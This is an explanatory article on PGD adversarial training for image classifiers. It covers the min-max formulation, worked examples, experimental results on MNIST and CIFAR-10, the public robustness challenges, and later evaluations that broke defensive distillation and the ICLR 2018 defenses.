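Mądry and colleagues posted their paper in June 2017 and published it in 2018 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They used the min-max objective that three groups had written down in 2015, but studied the inner problem of finding the worst perturbation much more closely than those groups had. They concluded that projected gradient descent (PGD) solves this problem well enough for adversarial training.

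### The objective

Mądry and colleagues write the training problem as

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎~D [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

As before, θ stands for the network's parameters, δ for the perturbation and L for the cross-entropy loss. The other symbols have these meanings:

- D is the distribution that images and labels come from, and (x, y) is one labelled image from it.
- S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, which in most of the paper is the ℓ∞ ball.
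- E is the average over all images and labels in D.
- ρ(θ) is therefore the average loss when an attacker does the worst possible thing to every image.

A training program has only a finite number of images, so it estimates ρ(θ) from batches of them.

The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker can choose a different perturbation for each image. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex–nonconcave minimax problems*, give a version in which the attacker must use the same perturbation on every image, which makes an attacker with the same budget weaker.

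The order of the minimization and maximization also matters. The defender chooses the parameters first, and the attacker responds to them. Suppose the loss is (θ − δ)², with θ and δ both between −1 and 1. The defender's best choice is θ = 0, and the attacker can then raise the loss to 1 by choosing δ = −1 or δ = 1. If the attacker had to move first, the defender could set θ = δ and reduce the loss to 0.

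A saddle point is a pair of choices that neither side can improve on alone, and it can exist only if the order of moves makes no difference. The loss in this example has no saddle point. Luo and colleagues point out that the same can happen with neural networks, whose loss is neither convex in the parameters nor concave in the perturbation. "Saddle-point problem" is still a common name for the objective, but training only has to find parameters with a low worst-case loss.

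A low enough value of ρ(θ) would guarantee robustness against every attack in S, including attacks nobody has invented yet. If the cross-entropy is below 0.69, the true label has a probability above one half, so when the worst-case loss for an image is below 0.69, the network classifies every point of the ball correctly. If the average worst-case loss is 0.069, at most about 10% of images have a worst-case loss of 0.69 or more, so robust accuracy is at least about 90%. These guarantees require the true maximum loss, but an attack gives only a lower bound on it.

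### Attacks and training as parts of one problem

FGSM, FGSM with a random first step, and PGD are all attempts to solve the inner maximization. In the slides for their 2017 talk, Mądry and colleagues describe finding the best attack and evaluating the worst-case loss as the same task. Researchers can therefore compare attacks on a network by the loss each attack reaches.

The outer minimization is adversarial training. FGSM finds the worst perturbation for a linear approximation of the loss, so training on the FGSM version of every image is the linearized case of the min-max problem. The min-max formulation also includes ensemble adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues treat as a more thorough search for the inner maximum.

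It also shows how adversarial training relates to ordinary data augmentation. In their 2018 lecture notes, Mądry and colleagues write that augmentation replaces the maximum with an average over random transformations:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎~D [ average over random δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

A network can do well on this average even if a few perturbations cause a very high loss. The min-max objective counts only the worst perturbation, however rare it is.

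### PGD training step by step

PGD starts at a random point of the norm ball and repeats a small signed step:

x₀ = x + u, with each entry of u drawn uniformly between −ε and ε

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves a point outside the ball to the nearest point inside it. For the ℓ∞ ball, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. Apart from the random start, projected gradient descent is the basic iterative method that Kurakin and colleagues used in 2016.

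The name "projected gradient descent" can be confusing because the attack raises the loss. It comes from treating the attack as descent on the negative of the loss. Cevher (2023), in the EPFL lecture *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, calls the name incorrect and says practitioners usually prefer signed steps to steps along the gradient. Mądry and colleagues chose signed steps because they make the step size simpler to set.

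For each batch, the training program does the following:

1. It reads a batch of images and their labels.
2. It moves each image to a random point in its norm ball.
3. It computes the input gradient at the current point and moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. It clips every pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid brightness range.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times, with the parameters unchanged.
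6. It computes the parameter gradient of the average loss on the perturbed images and updates the parameters to lower that loss.

The update uses only the perturbed images, whereas Goodfellow et al. and Kurakin et al. mixed in clean ones. The objective has no separate term for clean images because each clean image is already in the ball. Its loss can't be higher than the worst-case loss, so reducing the worst-case loss far enough also makes the network accurate on clean images.

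Mądry and colleagues used 40 PGD steps of size 0.01 on MNIST, with ε = 0.3, and 7 steps of size 2/255 on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255. These steps can change a pixel's value by up to 0.4 on MNIST, within an allowed range at most 0.6 wide, and by up to 14/255 on CIFAR-10, within a range at most 16/255 wide. They ran PGD only once per image in each pass through the data, because the next pass would start from a new random point.

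### A worked example

Consider an image with two pixels. Let a and b be the changes to them, measured in units of ε, so that both lie between −1 and 1. Suppose the loss is

L = 2 + 0.1a + 0.2b − ab

The clean image, (0, 0), has a loss of 2. The slope in a is 0.1 − b and the slope in b is 0.2 − a, so the gradient at the clean image is (0.1, 0.2). Both slopes are positive, so FGSM moves both pixels up by the full budget to (1, 1). The linear approximation gives a loss of 2.3 there, but the actual loss is 2 + 0.1 + 0.2 − 1 = 1.3, which is lower than the loss on the clean image.

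Smaller steps from the same starting point don't solve the problem. With a step of 0.25, the attack first moves to (0.25, 0.25), where the loss is 2.01. The gradient there is (−0.15, −0.05), so the next step goes back to (0, 0). The attack alternates between these two points forever.

A random start usually avoids this. The table follows PGD with steps of 0.25 from two starting points.

| Steps taken | First run | Loss | Second run | Loss |
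|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.1, 0.3) | 2.08 | (0.3, −0.1) | 2.04 |
| 1 | (−0.35, 0.55) | 2.27 | (0.55, −0.35) | 2.18 |
| 2 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 2.58 | (0.8, −0.6) | 2.44 |
| 3 | (−0.85, 1) | 2.97 | (1, −0.85) | 2.78 |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | 3.10 | (1, −1) | 2.90 |

Clipping first takes effect at step 3, when one pixel would otherwise reach 1.05. After step 4, both pixels are at the edge of their ranges and the gradient still points outward, so further steps don't move them.

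This loss is linear in each pixel when the other is fixed, so its maximum must be at a corner of the box. The four corners have losses of 3.1, 2.9, 1.3 and 0.7. The run from (−0.1, 0.3) therefore finds the true maximum, and the run from (0.3, −0.1) finds a local maximum that is only 0.2 lower.

Random starts can also fail. With steps of 0.25, about 12% of uniformly random starts in this box end up oscillating, as the start at (0, 0) did. Three independent starts all oscillate less than 0.2% of the time, so testers often run PGD from several random starts and keep the highest loss.

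For this image, FGSM training would update the parameters on an example with a loss of 1.3, and training on uniform random noise would use examples with an average loss of 2. Both are below the loss of 3.1 that an attacker can cause. PGD training would in most cases use an example with a loss of 3.1 or 2.9.

### What the loss surface looked like

The example has two pixels and four corners, but an MNIST image has 784 pixels. Its inner problem could have so many local maxima, with such different losses, that PGD would rarely find a good one. Similar worries had led the 2015 groups to settle for a single step.

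Densely sampling a ball with so many dimensions is not a realistic alternative. Luo and colleagues do use samples, but they need fewer because they use the gradient at each one to estimate how much higher the loss could be nearby. They still call the inner maximization a computational bottleneck in 2026, and their experiments use a toy problem and logistic regression on two datasets.

Mądry's group ran PGD many times on the same image and compared where the runs ended. They did this on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, with normally trained and adversarially trained networks.

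In the first experiment, Madry et al. ran PGD 20 times on each of several test images, starting each run at a uniformly random point in the ball around the image. The loss rose fairly consistently and levelled off after a small number of steps. The final losses for each image were close together, especially on CIFAR-10, and were much lower on the adversarially trained networks than on the ordinary ones.

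For the second, they took five images from each dataset and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random points until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image again fell in a narrow range, with no outliers.

The maxima were far apart. The ℓ2 distance between two of them was close to the expected distance between two random points in the ball, and the angle between their perturbations was close to 90°. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, two random points in the ball are about 1.4 apart, ignoring the limits on pixel values, while a corner of the ball is only 1.7 from the original image. PGD therefore found many different perturbations that were about equally harmful.

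Along a straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Similarly, the loss in the two-pixel example falls from 3.1 to about 2 and rises again to 2.9 along the line from (−1, 1) to (1, −1).

Some of the perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so a linear approximation would predict that they lower the loss. In the example, the linear approximation at (0, 0) predicts a loss of 1.9 at the corner (1, −1), but the true loss there is 2.9. On real networks, the perturbations also aligned less with the original gradient as ε grew, which helps explain why one-step attacks do worse at large ε.

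Mądry and colleagues also measured the loss along straight lines from five CIFAR-10 images to their FGSM and PGD examples. The loss sometimes rose faster at first on the line to the FGSM example, but near the edge of the ball it was always higher on the line to the PGD example.

These experiments show that repeated runs of PGD reach similar losses, but they don't show that the runs find the true maximum. If 100,000 random starts all miss a much higher maximum, we can say with 95% confidence that the starting points leading to it fill less than about 0.003% of the ball. In 784 dimensions, a region that small can still contain a vast number of points. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated maxima with much higher losses could exist, but argue that first-order methods would have trouble finding them.

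### The first-order adversary

This argument led Mądry and colleagues to conjecture that no first-order attacker will find significantly higher maxima than PGD does. A first-order attacker uses only the loss and its gradient with respect to the input. If the conjecture holds, a network that is robust to PGD is robust to every first-order attack.

They compare this to cryptography, where a system usually counts as secure if it resists attackers with limited computing power. Trying every key would break a typical cipher, but there are too many keys to try in practice. Cryptographers therefore consider only attackers whose computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the key. Similarly, a robust network might still have adversarial examples that no practical attacker could find.

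Mądry and colleagues limited the attacker's information rather than the attacker's computing time because researchers understand little about how computationally hard many machine-learning problems are. They chose first-order information because nearly all large-scale machine learning relies on gradients. They expected stronger protection against transfer attacks, in which the attacker has no access to the target network's gradients.

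The analogy is weaker than it may sound, because cryptographers rely on specific mathematical problems that many people have tried to solve for decades, whereas the evidence for this conjecture in 2017 came from one group's experiments on two small datasets. Attackers also don't have to use gradients, and the slides for the 2017 talk list as a "key caveat" that the group had checked its attacks only from the first-order perspective.

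The conjecture also depends on what the attacker maximizes. An attacker wants a wrong label, but PGD usually maximizes cross-entropy, which is only a substitute for that goal. In a four-class example from Cevher's lecture, the true label is "dog", and the table shows the network's probabilities after two different perturbations.

| Perturbation | Dog | Cat | Frog | Clown | Cross-entropy | Predicted label |
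|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | Cat |
| B | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.35 | Dog |

An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy prefers perturbation B, although only A causes an error.

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) proposes giving the attacker and the network different objectives. For each wrong label, the attacker searches for the perturbation that raises that label's score furthest above the true label's, then keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. The network trains on the perturbed image with the usual cross-entropy loss. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong labels, so the attacker runs nine searches per image instead of one.

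Cevher, a co-author, reports the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks tested with 10-step PGD. The network trained with ordinary 10-step PGD reached 46.7% at its best but fell to 39.9% by the end of training. The network trained with the new method, also using 10 steps, reached 45.7% and ended at 45.4%. In this comparison, the new objective did not raise the best accuracy, but it nearly eliminated the decline late in training.

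### Why training uses the gradient at the worst perturbation

Huang and colleagues had shown in 2015 why training can hold the worst perturbation fixed while it updates the parameters. For the same purpose, Mądry and colleagues use Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s. Let φ(θ) be the worst-case loss for one image. If the parameters move a short distance in the direction h, then

rate of change of φ = max over all worst perturbations δ* of h · ∇θL(θ, x + δ*, y)

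If a single perturbation maximizes the loss, the gradient of φ is the gradient of the loss at that perturbation, and a small enough step against it lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't fully meet the theorem's conditions. Many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so the loss has kinks where it isn't differentiable. PGD may also stop at a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues reply that training will practically never land exactly on a kink, and that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, so the update still helps against an attacker confined to that region. But *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which a poor solution to the inner problem is useless for training, because the gradient there is zero and the parameters stop moving.

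The 2017 paper also overstated a corollary to the theorem. It claimed that if several perturbations tie for worst, a step against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient isn't zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved this with a counterexample. The original proof showed that the worst-case loss rises in the direction of the gradient, but when there are ties, it doesn't follow that the loss falls in the opposite direction.

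Cevher, who also worked on the correction, illustrates the mistake with the loss θδ, where δ lies between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ gives the same loss, so every choice maximizes it. If the attacker picks δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, and a descent step makes θ negative, which raises the worst-case loss.

The parameters in that example were already at their best value, but the same thing can happen when improvement is possible. Suppose two perturbations tie for the highest loss, and the loss has parameter gradients (2, 1) at one and (−1, 1) at the other. A small step of size η against (2, 1) lowers the loss at the first perturbation by 5η but raises it at the second by η, so the worst-case loss goes up. A small step in the direction (0, −1) would lower the loss at both.

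Latorre and colleagues' alternative, Danskin's Descent Direction, collects several adversarial examples for each update and combines their gradients to find a direction that lowers the loss on all of them. In this example, it would weight (2, 1) by one third and (−1, 1) by two thirds to get (0, 1), then step in the opposite direction.

Exact ties are probably rare in real training, but near-ties may be common. In the talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher points out that PGD typically finds perturbations that are far apart but have similar losses, as Mądry and colleagues also saw. Because training steps have a finite length, an update against one perturbation can raise the loss of a nearly tied one above the old maximum.

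In practice, the lack of a guaranteed descent direction doesn't seem to matter much, as Cevher also concludes in a lecture. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily during training. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues' method improved robustness faster than PGD training early on, in networks with smooth units and no batch normalization. PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalization, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why.

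## What did the 2017 experiments show, and why did they persuade the field?

Theory could not fully explain why PGD training worked, but networks trained this way were hard to attack. Mądry and colleagues reported that under the strongest attack they tried, their networks were 89.3% accurate on MNIST and 45.8% accurate on CIFAR-10. They released their code and invited other researchers to break the networks. Over the next few years, outside attacks lowered these figures by only a few percentage points.

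### Results on MNIST

The MNIST network was small, with two convolutional layers (32 and 64 filters) and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. After ordinary training it labelled 99.2% of clean test digits correctly, but FGSM with ε = 0.3 reduced this to 6.4%. Mądry and colleagues then trained the same design on 40-step PGD examples with the same ε. The table gives the accuracy of the PGD-trained network.

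| Attack, ε = 0.3 | Network used to make the examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | The network itself | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | The network itself | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | The network itself | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | The network itself | 89.3% |
| PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss, 40 steps | The network itself | 94.0% |
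| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | A separately trained copy | 95.7% |
| FGSM | A network of a different design | 95.4% |

With 20 restarts of 100 steps, the attack computes 2,000 gradients per image, compared with 40 in training. Restarts helped the attacker more than extra steps did. Going from one run to 20 lowered accuracy by 2.8 points at 40 steps, and going from 40 steps to 100 lowered it by 1.4.

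The experiments used the Carlini–Wagner loss to check the attack's objective, since an attack can raise the cross-entropy without causing an error. Security researchers Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had proposed this loss, which compares the network's score for the true label with its highest score for any other label. On this network, attacks using it lowered accuracy slightly less than attacks using cross-entropy with the same number of steps.

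### Results on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained the wide network on seven-step PGD examples.

| Attack, ε = 8/255 | Network used to make the examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss, 30 steps | The network itself | 46.8% |
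| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss, 30 steps | A separately trained copy | 78.7% |
| FGSM | A copy with ordinary training | 85.6% |

Under 20-step PGD, the same wide network had scored 3.5% after ordinary training and 0.0% after training on FGSM, so 45.8% was a large improvement. But an attacker who changed each pixel by at most eight brightness levels could still cause an error on more than half of the test images. Mądry and colleagues called the robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory". In their 2017 talk they described the MNIST results as "pretty satisfying" and said that CIFAR-10 needed more work. The paper's introduction is more optimistic, suggesting that secure neural networks are "within reach".

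The results don't show the usual signs of gradient masking. More attack steps lowered accuracy on both datasets, and attacks computed on the network itself lowered it more than attacks transferred from other networks. On CIFAR-10, the PGD-trained network was only 10.3 points less accurate under 20-step PGD than under FGSM, whereas the FGSM-trained network's accuracy had collapsed under PGD. The figures are still upper limits on robust accuracy.

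### What the MNIST network learned

The MNIST network was small enough for Mądry and colleagues to inspect its parameters. A filter in the first layer multiplies a small patch of pixels by a grid of weights and adds up the results. The PGD-trained network used only three of its 32 first-layer filters, and each of the three had a single weight that wasn't zero. A filter like this only rescales the image. With the constant and the ReLU that follow it, the output for a pixel of brightness x is

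ReLU(αx − β)

The filter's output is zero for every pixel darker than β/α, so the filter works as a brightness threshold. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.5. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3, and the output stays at zero. White pixels are less well protected. If the attacker lowers one from 1 to 0.7, the output falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

A second network, trained from different random starting parameters, also kept three threshold filters. Both networks learned similar constants in their output layers, which made them less likely to predict certain digits. Mądry and colleagues suggest that the networks learned this because those digits are especially easy to attack.

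Nobody had programmed these features. When the researchers built them into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled that network on every test image.

Tramèr and colleagues had more success with a simpler method. They took a convolutional network with ordinary training and rounded every input pixel to 0 or 1. Under an iterative white-box attack with ε = 0.3, the network kept at least 88.6% accuracy, close to the PGD-trained network's 89.3%.

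Rounding works because MNIST images are already almost black and white. In an average image, over 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can push a pixel across the halfway point only if it starts between 0.2 and 0.8. Only 6% of pixels, about 47 of the 784, start in that range.

The comparison between the two methods is rough. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which makes it harder to attack with gradients, and a stronger attack might have found more errors. Rounding may also have worked where the hand-built thresholds failed because it removes small changes to both dark and bright pixels, while a single threshold filter removes only the changes to dark ones.

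MNIST therefore probably makes PGD training look better than it is. Its ε of 0.3 is nearly ten times the 8/255 used for CIFAR-10, but most of that perturbation is useless against a network that uses only whether each pixel is dark or bright. Tramèr and colleagues know of no similarly simple way to remove perturbations from ImageNet photographs, and suggest this may explain why white-box robustness is so hard to achieve on ImageNet. They also ask why adversarial training needs so much effort to learn a robust solution for MNIST that is easy to write down.

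The CIFAR-10 result is better evidence for the method because colour photographs contain many intermediate pixel values, and rounding them would destroy much of the picture.

### An open invitation to break the networks

Mądry and colleagues ended their talk slides by asking others to "break our model, because we couldn't". They had set up a public contest for each dataset, with rules in *MNIST challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) and *CIFAR10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017).

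In the first, black-box stage, the organizers published the training code and the network's design but kept the trained parameters secret. They also published a digital fingerprint of the parameter file so anyone could later check that they hadn't switched networks. Contestants altered all 10,000 test images within the permitted ε and emailed them in. The organizers ran the images through the secret network and listed the most successful attacks on a leaderboard.

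The organizers released the secret MNIST network in October 2017 and the CIFAR-10 one in December, then opened white-box leaderboards. The table compares the organizers' best initial attack with the best attack listed later. The CIFAR-10 white-box figure is the best as of August 2018.

| Contest | Accuracy under the organizers' attack | Accuracy under the best listed attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black-box | 96.08% (June 2017) | 92.76% (September 2017) |
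| MNIST, white-box | 89.62% (November 2017) | 88.00% (August 2021) |
| CIFAR-10, black-box | 63.39% (July 2017) | 63.39%, no improvement |
| CIFAR-10, white-box | 47.04% (December 2017) | 44.71% (August 2018) |

Florian Tramèr beat the organizers' black-box MNIST attacks within a day. A week later, Tramèr lowered the network's accuracy to 93.54% by training three copies of it with the published method and running PGD against all three. The best black-box entry, AdvGAN, used a separate neural network to generate the perturbations.

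The black-box results are fairly weak evidence of security. Mądry and colleagues had received only about fifteen MNIST submissions when they wrote the conference version of their paper, and contestants couldn't freely query the secret network.

The white-box results are stronger evidence, because anyone could download the network and work on it for as long as they liked. On MNIST, the best of twelve outside entries over nearly four years lowered accuracy only 1.6 points further than the organizers' 50-restart PGD attack. One of the twelve, Square Attack, uses no gradients and lowered accuracy to 88.25%. These results fit the conjecture that PGD is hard to beat by much, at least on this small network. On CIFAR-10, part of the decline came from running the organizers' own 20-step PGD attack with ten restarts, which lowered accuracy from 47.04% to 45.21%.

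### Why the paper had so much influence

The paper was not unusually prominent at first. Mądry and colleagues presented it as a contributed talk at a workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference in 2017 and as a poster at ICLR 2018.

Mądry and colleagues' own argument for their method was that they first stated what the network should be secure against, then designed the defense to provide that security. In their 2017 talk, they contrasted this approach with an "arms race" in which researchers build a defense against known attacks and others soon break it with a new or better-tuned attack. For example, defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first, had resisted one attack until other researchers tuned that attack to defeat it.

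Later authors associate this goal with the 2017 paper. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of work on robustness testing, credits it with formalizing adversarial training as a min-max problem and with defining the standard CIFAR-10 benchmark at ε = 8/255. But the min-max objective had been in print since 2015, so a clear goal can't fully explain why the paper persuaded the field.

The 2015 papers lacked a convincing way to pursue the goal, and PGD provided one. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) says that PGD became the default for adversarial training because researchers widely consider it a strong first-order attack.

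PGD's simplicity probably helped too, although this is an inference. In *Reflections towards evaluating the robustness*, Carlini calls the attack he developed with Wagner "too complicated". By default it ran for 10,000 iterations, with a further 20-step search to tune its settings. An attack that slow would have been impractical to run on every training image.

The challenges gave other researchers fixed networks to test and compare with their own, and this use continued after the contests ended. In 2020, a NeurIPS reviewer asked for a comparison between a new defense and the networks from the two challenges. The reviewer also criticized the new defense's PGD test for its non-standard settings and lack of random restarts.

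Independent attacks also tested the 2017 results. In early 2018, a case study by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated most of the defenses it examined from that year's ICLR, but it did not disprove the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD training. RBC Borealis' *Our key takeaways ICLR 2018* (2018), a report by researchers from a Canadian bank's AI institute, said that seven of eight defense papers "were broken before the ICLR conference even started". It concluded that defenses without a theoretical guarantee were less reliable than they seemed. PGD training has no such guarantee for real networks either, so its reputation depended on its record against attacks.

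Tramèr and colleagues gave a similar reason in the conference version of their paper. After noting that many other defenses remained vulnerable to attackers who adapted to them, they wrote that adversarial training "appears to hold the greatest promise for learning robust models". They were not neutral, since two of them, Kurakin and Goodfellow, had helped to develop adversarial training, but they had also shown how badly its one-step version could fail.

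PGD training seems to have persuaded the field mainly because it survived attacks, unlike other defenses that had also reported good results. Surviving attacks wasn't sufficient, however, since several groups had published certified defenses by early 2018, and these can't be broken within their stated limits. Tramèr and colleagues describe the certified guarantees as covering small perturbations on MNIST. PGD training had no proof, but it gave useful robustness on CIFAR-10 as well, and anyone with the code could reproduce the results.

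By 2019 the method was a standard example of a defense. In the conference talk *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini (2019) used it to explain what a defense is.

### Its use as a baseline today

PGD training is still a standard point of comparison. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) calls adversarial training the dominant framework for defense and cites Mądry and colleagues for it. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks build on the method, often with millions of synthetic training images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a 2024 network with 68.94% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, measured with stronger attacks than those used in 2017. A few other networks rank above it.

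The 2017 paper also influenced how researchers report results. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits Mądry and colleagues with popularizing accuracy under a PGD attack as a measure of robustness, which researchers usually report alongside clean accuracy.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (September 2026) compares its method with two "standard adversarial training baselines". These are PGD training and TRADES, a 2019 variant that penalizes differences between a network's predictions on clean and perturbed images. Both baselines train on 10-step attacks instead of the original seven, but ε is still 8/255, and the PGD test still takes 20 steps of 2/255.

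## How did standards for evaluating defenses change?

Early tests of defenses, such as those by Shaham and colleagues in 2015, mostly used fixed sets of adversarial examples or plotted accuracy under FGSM. Both approaches can miss inputs that fool the defended network. By 2020, researchers expected anyone proposing a defense to test it with attacks designed specifically to defeat it.

### Defensive distillation

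Defensive distillation did very well against the attacks available when it appeared. It changes how a network turns its scores into probabilities. A network computes one score for each label, known as a logit, and the softmax function converts these logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Defensive distillation first trains a network at a high "temperature" T, which makes its output probabilities more even than at the ordinary setting of T = 1. The network's probabilities for the training images then serve as labels for a second network of the same size, which trains at the same temperature but classifies new images at T = 1. In the original tests, the defense reduced the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

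*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) found that the attacks had failed largely because of rounding. During training, the second network learns much larger logits to compensate for the division by T. At T = 100, their absolute values summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. The logits remain large when T returns to 1.

In a classifier with two labels, if the true label's logit is 5 higher than the other's, the true label has a probability of 0.993. If the gap grows to 500, the other label's probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss also rounds to zero, so the attack can't use it to choose how to change the input, even if an adversarial example is close by.

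Carlini and Wagner avoided this problem by working with the logits directly. For a chosen wrong label t, their attack solves

minimize ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f = max(highest logit of any other label − logit of t, −κ)

As in Szegedy and colleagues' search, the constant c balances the size of the perturbation against the change of label, and the attack tries several values of c. With κ = 0, f reaches its minimum as soon as t has the highest logit. A larger κ makes the attack search for an example that the network misclassifies more confidently. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f and found that the choice could change the quality of the results by a factor of three.

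The attack succeeded on every image they tried, with or without distillation. When the target was a randomly chosen wrong label, distillation increased the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Even a perturbation of 0.60, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, would change each color value by less than three brightness levels.

Distillation also failed against transferred examples. Carlini and Wagner increased κ, the confidence parameter in their attack, to make high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary network, and these fooled the distilled network. They recommended this transfer test as a simple check for any new defense.

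*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) examined three combinations of weak defenses, one of which simplified an image in several ways to expose an attack. Each combination failed against an attack designed for it that used small perturbations.

### The ICLR 2018 defenses

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* extended this kind of testing to defenses accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined all nine that were presented as robust to white-box attacks but had no mathematical proof of robustness. They left out two certified defenses, as well as ensemble adversarial training, which was presented as secure only against black-box attacks.

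Seven of the nine relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. This is gradient masking that comes from the design of the defense, whereas in one-step adversarial training the network learns it. They identified three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defense includes a step such as rounding that has no useful slope.
- Stochastic gradients come from defenses that randomly alter the image or the network, so each gradient reflects only one random draw.
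- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, in which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows too large to use.

The table compares the accuracy that each defense's designers reported with its accuracy under the new attacks. A dash means Athalye, Carlini and Wagner give no comparable figure.

| Defense | Method | Obfuscated gradients | Reported | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
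| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of 1s and 0s | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses the image or rebuilds it from clean patches, among other methods | Shattered, some also stochastic | Over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects unusual distances between an input and its neighbours | Shattered | – | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random units | Stochastic | – | 0% |
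| Randomization | Resizes and pads the image at random | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar generated one | Vanishing or exploding | – | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds examples made on an earlier network | None | 16% | 15% |
| PGD adversarial training | Trains on multi-step examples | None | 45.8% | 47% |

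The rows aren't directly comparable. Input transformations and randomization were tested on ImageNet, Defense-GAN on MNIST, and the rest on CIFAR-10. Most had an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of about 8/255, but cascade training had about half that, and input transformations and Defense-GAN had ℓ2 limits. Local intrinsic dimensionality's designers also said they had not intended it as a defense.

### How the new attacks worked

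For shattered gradients, the attack runs the defense normally to get the network's output but replaces the defense with a smooth function when computing the gradient. Suppose a defense rounds a pixel from 0.62 to 0.6 before classification. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the true gradient is zero. But rounding barely changes the pixel, so the attacker can ignore it when computing the gradient and use the classifier's slope at 0.6. This gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide an attack over many steps.

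Against stochastic gradients, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws. Suppose the true slope for a pixel is 1, and the randomness adds or subtracts 3 with equal probability. A single draw gives 4 or −2, so it points the wrong way half the time. The average of 25 draws points the wrong way about 5% of the time. The designers of the randomization defense had called an attack over many more random patterns "computationally impossible", but averaging reduced the defense's accuracy to zero.

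Some defenses run a long procedure that replaces the image with a cleaner-looking one. An attacker can avoid computing a gradient through this procedure by searching only among images that the procedure leaves unchanged. This approach would completely defeat an ideal version of Defense-GAN. The real version doesn't preserve these images perfectly, so Athalye, Carlini and Wagner substituted a smooth function for the procedure and succeeded on 45% of images. They count this attack as a partial success and their attacks on the other six defenses as complete successes.

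PGD adversarial training kept the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported, even under the new attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner noted that the 2017 paper already included every check for masked gradients that they recommended. Their attacks did not disprove the claims for cascade training either, but those claims were much weaker than the ones for PGD training, which kept over 70% accuracy at the same ε.

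Adding another defense to PGD training did not improve robustness, and adding thermometer encoding reduced it. Thermometer encoding combined with multi-step adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but the new attack lowered this to 30%, well below the accuracy of PGD training alone. The inner maximization was too weak because training used an attack that worked poorly against the encoding, so the network never learned to resist stronger attacks.

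### A weak attack as a measurement error

In the min-max formulation, robust accuracy depends on the worst perturbation in a specified set. An attack that misses the harmful perturbations makes accuracy look too high. The 80% first reported for thermometer encoding with adversarial training was a measurement error of this kind.

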